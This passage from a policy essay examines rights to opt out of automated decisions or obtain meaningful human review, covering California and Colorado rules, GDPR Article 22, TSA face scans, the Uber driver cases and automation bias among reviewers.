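A business does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and must consider whatever the person sends in. The appeal must be easy to make and take few steps.

The exception lets the business choose whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. If the landlord's company chooses the appeal, the renter can no longer stop the software from assessing her application, and can ask for a human only if it rejects her. An appeal doesn't help someone who objects to automated screening itself, particularly if the software accepts her.

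The appeal also has procedural burdens that the opt-out lacks. The company must verify her identity. It has 45 days to answer, or 90 if it explains the delay, and the exception does not require it to hold the flat in the meantime. She may win the appeal after somebody else has moved in. A long deadline does less harm to a student appealing a decision about next year's course.

A person who has been refused may also have forgotten that she can appeal. The company has to tell her about the appeal in the notice it shows before the decision, when she has nothing to appeal yet. The California Privacy Protection Agency's draft would have required another notice after an adverse decision, but the agency deleted that requirement. The company can still repeat the instructions for appealing in the refusal, at almost no cost.

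Still, an appeal can serve people better than an opt-out. If the software would accept 600 of 1,000 applicants and the human route takes three weeks longer, everyone who opts out waits the extra three weeks, including those the software would have accepted at once. With an appeal, only the 400 refused applicants need to act, and they know what outcome they are contesting. For people who care only about the outcome, a fast appeal is usually better. The exception would be easier to defend if the deadline depended on the type of decision, such as days for a flat and weeks for a course.

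Businesses will probably prefer appeals for a different reason. If 5 percent of the 1,000 applicants opted out, staff would have to assess 50 applications, but if 5 percent of the refused applicants appealed, they would have to assess only 20. A business can also avoid both by involving a human from the start, because, as National Law Review points out, a system with enough human involvement falls outside the definition of ADMT. The person must know how to use the output, examine it along with other relevant information and have the power to decide differently. A business that meets this standard gives applicants much of what an opt-out is meant to provide. However, a business could claim to meet the standard without doing so, which would leave applicants with neither an opt-out nor an appeal, and they would struggle to tell that the claim was false.

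Employers and colleges have a wider exception. They do not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if they use the software only to assess how well someone would perform, it works for that purpose, and it does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that allocates work or sets pay. The notice must name the exception, but the employer is the first to judge whether the software works.

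### What job applicants would choose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested how much applicants care about these options. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific, showed each of them eight pairs of invented hiring systems, and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. This was a conjoint experiment, in which several features vary at random so that researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

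The systems differed in who made the decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, which was 10, 20 or 30 percent. They could also include an explanation, the option to have a human decide from the start, human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that applicants choose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
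| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

Participants chose systems with an opt-out about 56 percent of the time and systems without one about 44 percent. As Wang and colleagues had predicted, a human decision-maker had the largest effect of the four features they set out to test, and the audit had the smallest.

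The researchers mainly wanted to know why people want these features. If applicants value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more in a system that makes more mistakes. But the value they placed on the appeal, the opt-out and the audit hardly changed between 10 and 30 percent wrongful rejections. Any change stayed within 5 percentage points, a margin the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. Applicants valued a human decision-maker slightly less at the highest error rate, the opposite of what would be expected if they wanted a human to correct errors, though this result depended on the statistical model.

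Wang and colleagues had also expected appeals and opt-outs to be worth more when a human already took part in the decision. They found this only for appeals, where the difference was 2.5 points, and again in only one of two models.

So applicants may want a say for its own sake. But the experiment can't rule out that, when the system made many mistakes, they saw more use for an appeal but also doubted that it would work, and the two effects cancelled out. The opt-out results are even harder to interpret, because nobody told participants how accurate the human alternative was. Someone who assumed that the human was about as inaccurate as the software would have had no reason to value the opt-out more as the software got worse.

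The features were also free, and participants did not have to wait three weeks for a human or wonder whether asking for one would annoy the employer, so the 12.9 points are probably close to the best case. People may also like a system that has an opt-out without using the opt-out.

Even with these limits, the results fit poorly with current hiring rules. California's exception can leave applicants with neither an appeal nor an opt-out. New York City requires a bias audit, the feature participants valued least. Employers there must also tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but as Wang and colleagues point out, they don't have to provide one.

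### Refusing a face scan at the airport

American airports offer an example of an opt-out that does burden the people who use it. At many checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a device photographs travellers and compares the picture with the one on their identity document. Travellers may decline, in which case the officer makes the comparison by eye. This alternative should be easy to provide, since the officer is already there. TSA's stated policy is that declining "will not take longer" and that travellers keep their place in line.

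*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analysed 420 survey responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. About 56 percent of respondents had not seen a sign about opting out, and 99 percent said no officer had told them they could. Of the 411 who reported whether they had asked to opt out, 237 had. Of those 237, 195 succeeded, 29 did not, and 13 could not tell whether they had.

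The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against the scans, collected these responses while telling people about their right to refuse. Its respondents were therefore much more likely than most travellers to ask to opt out, and people with a bad experience had more reason to write in. The survey is more useful for showing what problems can occur than for estimating how often travellers in general have them.

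The 174 people who did not ask are particularly informative:

| Reason for not asking to opt out | People |
|---|---|
| Did not know they could | 83 |
| Officers scanned them before they had a chance | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable or feared consequences | 35 |
| Simply answered that they had not asked | 8 |

An agency that counted these 174 travellers as willing participants would be wrong about most of them. Official complaints are no better a guide to whether travellers were willing. TSA identified only 97 complaints about the programme between May 2023 and February 2024, but its complaint form had no category for face scans.

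Staff made a large difference to how easily travellers could opt out. In March 2025 one traveller in Las Vegas asked to opt out of the photo, and the officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." When another traveller asked at the same airport that month, the officer closed the lane, left for five minutes, spent five more studying the documents and suggested that the traveller allow the photo next time. Both travellers had the same right under the same TSA policy, but only the first had a usable alternative.

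Officers gave 23 other respondents false information, such as that the scan was mandatory or that refusing would put them on a list. Another 27 described extra manual screening after they opted out, and the delay contributed to one of them missing a flight. Of the 192 people who described how officers treated them, about two-thirds reported something negative. Buolamwini and colleagues also mention 30 travellers who worried about time, some of whom would have opted out if they had not had a plane to catch.

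### When delay is a penalty

Human decisions take longer than automated ones, and some of that delay is unavoidable. A loan officer may need 40 minutes to read a file and a day to get a document from the borrower's bank. But these tasks probably account for very little of a six-week wait.

If ten people a week opt out, staff decide ten cases a week and 60 cases are waiting, each applicant waits six weeks. Staff already decide cases as fast as they arrive, so the backlog isn't growing. Clearing it at 40 minutes a case would take 40 hours, or one week's work for one extra person. After that the wait would stay short, unless the faster service led more people to opt out. A lender that leaves such a queue in place for years has therefore chosen the delay, whatever its reasons.

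It is therefore useful to compare the time a person waits with the time staff spend on the review, and to look at what the organisation does to limit the harm. The lender could guarantee the interest rate while the borrower waits, and a landlord could hold a flat for three days. At San Francisco's airport, a traveller who opted out waited about ten minutes because neither of two officers had the right tool to check a document by hand. The officers may not have meant to punish anyone, but TSA could have supplied the tool.

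### Fees, suspicion and less accurate humans

A €20 fee is less than the assumed €50 cost of a human assessment, so the lender could call it a fair contribution. For the borrower, it raises the required gap between a person and the software by only 5 percentage points (€20 / €400). For a customer who wants a €10-a-month phone contract, it equals two months' payments. The fee is hardest to justify when people need a human because the software works badly for them, since someone whose face the camera fails to recognise would be paying for the organisation's faulty equipment.

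Suspicion can deter people from choosing a human check even if the check is fast and free. Imagine 1,000 travellers, 10 of whom have something to hide and all refuse an automated scan. If 190 others refuse on principle, 5 percent of refusers are hiding something. If queues and rude officers discourage all but 10 of those others, the share rises to 50 percent. Officers then have better grounds for suspicion, which discourages still more innocent people. An organisation can interrupt this cycle by sending some people to the human check at random, so that being there reveals little about them.

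The human may also be less accurate than the machine. Suppose the software gets 10 percent of applications wrong and staff get 20 percent wrong. If 50 people opt out, the lender should expect five more errors. Huq's "well-calibrated machine decision" would be better for most of these people. But a borrower who has just returned from ten years abroad may be right to think that staff will assess her case better than a model trained on ordinary credit histories, even though staff do worse on average.

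The remedy depends on why the staff do worse. If they lack records that the software uses, the lender has made its own alternative unusable and should give them access. If they have the same records and still make more mistakes, the lender should publish the error rates for both staff and software and let people choose. The case for letting people choose is weaker when others bear the risk. A traveller may accept a less reliable identity check for herself, but the other passengers also have an interest in its accuracy.

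### Consent and detriment

Under EU law, the quality of the alternative affects whether consent is free. Recital 42 of the GDPR states that consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". A lender that relies on explicit consent under Article 22 therefore needs to offer a reasonable route to a human decision, because a borrower who agrees to an automated one only to avoid a six-week wait has arguably not consented freely. In California, a business does not need consent to use ADMT, so a poor alternative does not undermine its right to do so.

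It is fairer to compare borrowers who refuse the software with those who accept it now than with borrowers in the past. The lender could reply that refusing brings no detriment and that accepting only adds a faster service. Compared with the past, that is true if loans always took six weeks, but not if every borrower used to get an answer within three days. But a six-week loan becomes much less useful as car dealers and landlords come to expect quick answers and other buyers can pay the same afternoon.

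Consent can be freely given even if people must pay a moderate fee to refuse. In case C-252/21, decided on 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice held that Facebook must offer users who refuse certain data processing an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The case concerned a social network funded by advertising, where the fee replaces lost income. A lender already earns interest from the borrower, so it would find it harder to show that a fee is necessary.

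The detriment rule, however, applies only if the lender relies on consent. A lender that finds its human route too expensive to improve can rely on the contract exception instead, and the borrower can then get a human review only after being refused.

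## Human review that cannot change the outcome

Suppose the borrower asks for a review, and three weeks later someone at the lender opens her file. The reviewer sees a score below the cut-off, clicks "confirm" and opens the next file. A human has looked at the decision, but the borrower has gained nothing from the time she spent.

Such token approval does not count as human involvement under Article 22. The Working Party's guidelines require the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), noted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

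A workable definition is that a review is meaningful if the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome.

### Authority, information, time and competence

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists safeguards for those institutions, several of which match the four conditions:

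| Condition | How the borrower's review fails without it | A safeguard from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer finds the mistake but cannot approve the loan | A job description that explicitly allows overrides |
| Information | The reviewer sees the score but not the repaid debt | Plain-language reasons for each decision |
| Time | The reviewer has four minutes for a file that needs 40 | A maximum workload for each shift |
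| Competence | The reviewer doesn't know when the score is unreliable | Training on the system's limits and known failures |

Reviewers can have formal authority to overturn a decision and still be afraid to use it. A reviewer who approves a loan against the software's advice will have to explain why if the borrower defaults, but when a reviewer confirms a wrong refusal, the borrower goes elsewhere and nobody at the lender learns that it was wrong. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people may choose not to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right.

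In other cases, people have no authority to change the outcome. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. That group oversaw the system rather than individual grades, but a call-centre agent who can only pass on a borrower's complaint similarly has no power to change the decision.

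A reviewer needs much more information than the score. If the screen shows a score of 540 and a cut-off of 560, the reviewer can check only that 540 is lower than 560. The reviewer needs the credit file and the borrower's bank statement to discover that the lender counted a loan the borrower had already repaid.

A reviewer who needs 40 minutes to read a file can decide about ten in a seven-hour day. If the lender assigns 100, each gets about four minutes. Some documented checks are far shorter. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These doctors were making first decisions rather than reviewing earlier ones, but they could not have read a medical file in that time. Cigna replied that the system handled simple, inexpensive procedures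 and did not deny anyone care, because the checks came after treatment.

A competent reviewer knows both the subject and the system. A reviewer who doesn't know that the lender's model is unreliable for people returning from abroad will take their short credit histories as a sign of risk. Someone who feels less expert than the software may also hesitate to overrule it. Even an expert with full authority and a complete file will miss a lot in four minutes.

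### Why a token review stops people from asking

A borrower's chance of success, *p*, depends on the reviewer as well as on her case. Let *q* be the chance that the refusal was wrong and *s* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong refusal. If reviewers never reverse correct refusals, *p* = *q* × *s*, and asking is worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose, as before, that success is worth €400 to the borrower, asking costs her €65 and there is an even chance that the refusal was wrong. She should ask only if reviewers correct at least 32.5 percent of wrong refusals. If they correct 4 percent, her request is worth €8 on average, so asking would not be worthwhile even if the lender replaced its long form with a single button and cut her cost to €10. If reviewers never change a refusal, simplifying the form cannot make asking worthwhile.

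If a lender's reviewers never changed a decision, borrowers who understood this would stop asking for reviews, while those who trusted the lender would go on spending €65 each. The lender could have an excellent request page, receive almost no requests, and present the low number as a sign that customers are satisfied. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention. Telling them about it would mostly waste their time if their requests went to reviewers like these.

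Token human involvement can also deprive people of legal rights. If a court accepts that a person took a real part in the original decision, the ban and safeguards in Article 22 do not apply. An organisation therefore has a reason to put a person in the process even if that person contributes nothing.

### Uber's reviewers in court

Dutch courts heard a case in which Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told each driver that the decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done.

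Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and employees on a risk team then investigated. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal. The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this explanation as "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

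On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the drivers. Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, it had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

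The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement sufficiently plausible.

The district court had accepted a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence that the employees had affected the result. The appeal court's approach is better, because any company can write a protocol and assign two people to it. Whether an employee interviewed the driver is still an imperfect test of human review. One employee might listen to a driver and then follow the software anyway, while another might clear a driver by checking the trip records, without a phone call. But an interview at least gives the driver a chance to add something the software did not have, and it is easier to prove afterwards that an interview took place than that an employee thought carefully.

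The ruling also entitled the three drivers to an explanation. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their weighting at an aggregate level, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that the court rejected the same defence from Ola, another ride-hailing company, in a linked case. But the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises that limit because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The limit also gives companies a further reason to claim that a human was involved.

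The drivers won but still did not get their explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply in two of the cases and owed €584,000 in penalties, or 146 days at €4,000 a day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, Uber had supplied further information only about the human review that the appeal court had already called symbolic.

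### The fine of August 2026

Uber could point to a risk team in the Amsterdam case, but on 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced a fine of €824,990,000 over decisions in which it found no human involvement. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the ratings stayed low, the systems closed the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

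Suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently closed such accounts without human review. The company denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

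The AP and Uber disagree about whether anyone looked at the accounts of drivers with low ratings before Uber permanently closed them. The figure of 126 doesn't settle this. It covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have affected many more people.

Uber also pointed to its human reviews and to drivers' opportunities to dispute suspensions. But a review that comes after a short suspension can be too late to prevent the loss of income. If a driver who earns €100 a day is suspended for three days, a reviewer on the fourth day can restore the account, but the driver has still lost €300 unless Uber pays compensation. The shorter the suspension, the less a driver gains from contesting it, so a company could wrongly suspend many drivers for short periods and receive few complaints.

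The fine for the automated decisions came about six years after the drivers' complaint, and eight years after 2018, when one of the drivers was suspended. The French human-rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of 171 drivers to the French data-protection authority, the CNIL. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Before it ruled on the automated decisions, it fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

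The drivers complained together, so they didn't have to argue 171 separate cases, and the result could protect drivers who never complained. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, just under half the legal maximum. A fine that large is enough to make other companies check their own procedures, but it doesn't compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek damages.

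### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Even a reviewer with the power and skill to reject a machine's advice may follow it when it is wrong. Researchers call this automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80 and 20 percent.

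These figures come from radiologists and may not hold for loan officers, but they illustrate how much deference could matter to the borrower. If her refusal had an even chance of being wrong and reviewers corrected 46 percent of wrong refusals, requesting a review would be worth €92 to her, more than the €65 it would cost. If reviewers corrected 20 percent, it would be worth €40, and she would be better off not asking.

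Evidence from real decisions is harder to interpret. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. This could be automation bias, or the officers may usually have had good reasons to agree with the tool. Finding out would require looking at cases in which the tool was clearly wrong.

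People may also defer to earlier opinions whether or not a machine produced them. In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants, a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but it doesn't help the borrower much, because her reviewer starts from a refusal whoever made it. The lender could reduce the problem by having reviewers form their own view before they see the software's decision.

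Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two work independently. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 percent of false fraud accusations. If they judge separately and either can stop a driver's deactivation, both will miss only 9 percent. If the second reviewer follows the first, they will still miss 30 percent. Uber's rule that two employees had to agree could have protected drivers well only if each employee had examined the case without relying on the software or the other's opinion.

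Some critics conclude that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine that justification before the agency goes ahead.

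The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts much of the diagnosis but wants to improve oversight rather than abandon it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. Its checklist includes inserting deliberate errors into reviewers' work to keep them alert, and periodically testing how they decide without the system. It also warns that human oversight is no "silver bullet", and that if a system needs frequent correction, organisations should fix the underlying problems before using it.

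Most of this evidence concerns people who see a machine's advice while making a decision. A complaint from the borrower and a bank statement showing that she repaid the loan give a reviewer a specific reason to doubt the software. Reviewers may therefore defer to the software less when someone has requested a review than when they are routinely approving its decisions, though none of these studies tested that.

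### California's corroboration rule

California's legislature has tried to specify what a human must do before an employer acts on an automated recommendation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, according to California Employment Law Report (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described it as the first such law in the United States.

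Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, they must have a human corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. Employees do not have to ask for this check, so it also protects those who don't know about the law.

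Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer can corroborate the system's output with the data behind it "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", which includes personnel files, managers' evaluations and interviews with witnesses. The word "or" is a weakness because it lets an employer argue that the system's own data is enough.

Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing an employee for 94 idle minutes in a shift. The reviewer opens the scanner log, counts 94 minutes without a scan and confirms the recommendation. But the scanner was broken, and the employee spent those minutes moving boxes by hand. The log can't show this, but the reviewer would have found out by talking to the employee or a supervisor for two minutes.

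A reviewer who checks only the data the software used can still catch some errors. They might notice that the log belongs to a different employee, that the software added up the minutes wrongly or that everyone on the shift had the same gap. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, 5 because the software misused correct data and 15 because the data was wrong or incomplete. Even a perfect reviewer who saw only that data might catch the 5 but would probably confirm most of the 15. Checking other sources as well could catch both kinds of error.

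Earlier proposals were stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 7, a 2025 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required a human reviewer to examine relevant information "not used by the ADS" (the automated decision system). A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 947 describes an "independent investigation" by the reviewer. The final law contains neither requirement. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, nevertheless says that reviewers will need to look at evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. That would be a sensible way to comply, but the law's text says only that a reviewer may use those sources.

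SB 947 gives the reviewer's conclusion real force, which meets part of the authority condition, but it sets no requirements for how long the reviewer should spend or what the reviewer should know. The employer must tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output and whom to contact for more information. The employee can also get a description of the personal data the system used. But the law gives no right to a second review, so an employee who discovers the broken scanner from that description has to find another way to challenge the dismissal.

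Late amendments narrowed the law further. They replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed deactivation from the decisions that require corroboration, so a ride-hailing driver who is not legally an employee would probably get no protection from it. An employer can also avoid the corroboration rule by arguing that it did not rely primarily on the system. But once an employee or the authorities show that the employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that claim or show that it followed the rules. This burden of proof resembles the Amsterdam appeal court's approach and should make a symbolic check harder to defend.

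The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful investigation costs $200 and the employer expects the authorities to catch one violation in ten, the expected penalty is only $50. Damages or an order to reinstate the employee could cost the employer much more, so the law's effect will depend heavily on whether the authorities pursue them.

### Whether the right has failed

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl considers the aims of the right in Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". Huq doubted that these aims could justify a general right to a human decision in the first place.

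The evidence on reviewers supports the criticism about accuracy. If people tend to confirm what a machine has decided, adding a person slows the process without correcting many errors. A tired or prejudiced reviewer can also introduce errors by overruling good decisions. On dignity, a borrower may find it worse to have someone click "confirm" after four seconds than to receive an openly automated refusal, because the lender has let her believe that somebody considered her case. The right also depends on people asking for review, so even an excellent reviewer cannot help those who give up.

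Adam-Prassl wants the law to promote human agency through involvement "before, after, and above the loop", instead of relying on a person inside the decision process. Employees could be involved before the loop by helping decide whether their employer should use a system at all, and a regulator could be involved above it through audits. Involvement after the loop could include the review the borrower wants. Adam-Prassl's conclusion is therefore a stronger argument against routine human approval of automated decisions than against a well-run appeal.

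Defenders of the right can reply that Uber's symbolic checks and four-second reviews show only that organisations have implemented it badly. If so, reviews should correct more errors when reviewers have better information and more independence. Britain's disability benefits offer some support for this, since the department changed more awards after it began phoning claimants for evidence, and tribunals overturned many decisions it had already confirmed. Both results suggest that how a review is done affects its outcome, at least when people made the original decisions.

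The radiologists had the training, images and authority to reject the AI's suggestions, but wrong suggestions still misled them. If meeting these conditions does not reliably prevent deference, better implementation may not be enough. Defenders of the right to human review also cannot blame every failure on poor implementation, because then no evidence could count against the right. They need to specify in advance how many errors a properly run review should correct, and accept that the right has failed if such reviews correct far fewer.

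Poor implementation is also partly predictable. A lender pays for each careful review but bears little of the loss from a wrong refusal, so it has a reason to hire too few reviewers and discourage them from changing decisions. A right that depends on organisations acting against their own interests needs outside enforcement, which took about six years in the Uber drivers' case.

Adam-Prassl is largely right about the accuracy of people who routinely approve a machine's output. The criticism applies less to a reviewer who works independently, hears from the affected person and can look at new evidence. The claim "failed on all counts" goes further than the evidence on dignity. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued an appeal about equally whether the system made few mistakes or many, which suggests that they wanted more from an appeal than accuracy. However, none of them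 had been through a token review.

The alternatives depend on enforcement too. A regulator that needs six years to act on a complaint may be just as slow to act on an audit. Better audits could reduce wrong refusals, but a borrower with somebody else's debt on her file would still need a person who could remove it and approve the loan.

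## Legal duties to make human review easy to request

Legislatures can grant a right to human review without regulating how people ask for it. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor its British counterpart, Article 22C, sets a deadline for the review or limits how many forms a person must complete first. If a lender accepted requests only by registered post, a borrower would still formally have the right to review. A court might eventually rule that the lender had made the right useless, but a rule requiring lenders to offer an online request form would save the borrower from having to go to court.

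### Article 12 of the GDPR

Article 12 contains most of the GDPR's rules on procedure. These rules cover requests under Articles 15 to 22, so they apply to human review as well as to access and erasure. An organisation must "facilitate" these requests, and under Recital 59 people should be able to make them electronically, especially if the organisation processes their data electronically. A lender that takes applications online could hardly justify accepting requests for review only by post.

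The lender must tell the borrower what it has done about her request without undue delay, and within one month at the latest. It can take up to two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must tell her so, with reasons, during the first month. If it refuses to act, it has a month to explain why and to tell her that she can complain to the data-protection authority or go to court. A six-week queue is therefore lawful only with a justified extension. In its guidelines on access requests, the European Data Protection Board accepts a temporary rush as a reason for an extension. But it expects organisations that handle a lot of data to be prepared for requests, so it would be hard to justify extensions by pointing to a permanent queue.

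The review must also be free, so the lender could not charge the borrower €20 for it. An organisation may charge a reasonable fee or refuse only if it can prove that requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because they are repetitive. In case C-416/23, decided in January 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted the word "excessive" in a similar rule on complaints to data-protection authorities. One person had sent the Austrian authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The Court held that the number alone did not make them excessive, and that the authority had to show that the person had an abusive intention. A borrower who asks for a second review because she has found her bank statement shows no such intention.

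Article 12 also allows an organisation to ask for more information to confirm identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. But it does not require a refusal notice to mention human review, limit the number of steps, specify who should conduct the review or suspend the refusal. Under Article 18, a borrower who disputes the accuracy of her data can make the lender restrict its use of the data while it checks them, but this does not get her the loan.

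In 2023 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it hard for drivers to request their data. The authority found that Uber had put the request form behind several menus in its app, when it could have chosen a more logical place, and that this made requests unnecessarily complicated. Drivers who did get their data received files so poorly organised that they were hard to interpret. The fine also covered missing information about how long Uber kept drivers' data and how it protected data sent outside Europe, so the amount doesn't show how much Uber would have been fined for the form alone.

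The decision is useful because the authority treated the placement of a form as a legal matter, even though the form worked. The case concerned access to data, but the same duty to facilitate requests applies to human review. However, the decision gives lenders no specific limit on how many menus a person may have to go through to reach a form.

### Colorado's ADMT Act

Colorado has tried to settle such details in advance. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (ADMT Act), which replaced the state's 2024 AI law before that law had taken effect. The new Act starts on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about loans, housing, jobs, education, healthcare, insurance and essential government services. Unlike California's opt-out rules, it applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. It also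 applies when software only helps a person decide, provided the software has more than a trivial effect on the outcome, so a loan officer's signature does not automatically take a refusal outside the Act.

Under Colorado's new AI law, a person who receives a refusal or another adverse outcome can see the data behind it, correct factual errors and ask for "meaningful human review". The organisation has 30 days after the decision to tell the person about the software's role and these rights. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news article, that individuals cannot sue under the law. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 organisations have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

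The Act also requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules before it takes effect, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains. The first draft came out on 11 August 2026. It aims in part to give people an "effective, non-burdensome way" to use their rights, according to the official statement of purpose, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*.

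### What the August draft requires

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* address nearly every step at which people drop out of the review process. Under the draft, a landlord that rejects a tenant must give the principal reasons, including any score and any factor that led to automatic rejection, and cannot simply cite its internal policies. Federal credit law already requires lenders to send refused applicants a notice with reasons. A lender can keep using that notice if it adds what Colorado requires, including how to ask for a review.

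The notice must contain a clearly labelled link that leads directly to the instructions and the request page. Anyone who asks for the instructions by phone or post must get them within 24 hours of the organisation receiving the request. People must be able to apply for a review at any hour and in a "minimal number of steps". An organisation that adds unnecessary links or steps may be breaking the rules. It may ask people to log in to an existing account, but not to create a new one.

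In the example of 1,000 wrongly refused borrowers, the lender corrected 76 errors. If every refusal included a direct link, perhaps 95 percent of the borrowers would learn of their right to a human review, and 95 percent of those would find out how to request one. The lender would then correct about 162 errors, or somewhat fewer if the additional borrowers reached by the link were less persistent.

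The organisation should confirm someone's identity with data it already has where possible, and it must delete any extra data soon after the check. It must not charge a fee, and if it insists on a notarised statement, it must pay the notary.

The draft's most generous rule is on evidence. If an organisation got data from someone else and has no documents to support them, the person's statement that the data are wrong is enough to have them corrected. Robodebt, by contrast, made people disprove the government's figures with old payslips. A lender could still argue that a credit agency's report counts as a supporting document. If so, a borrower whose file lists the debt of someone with the same name would have to find proof. After a correction, the person can have the organisation repeat the decision with the right data and send them the result.

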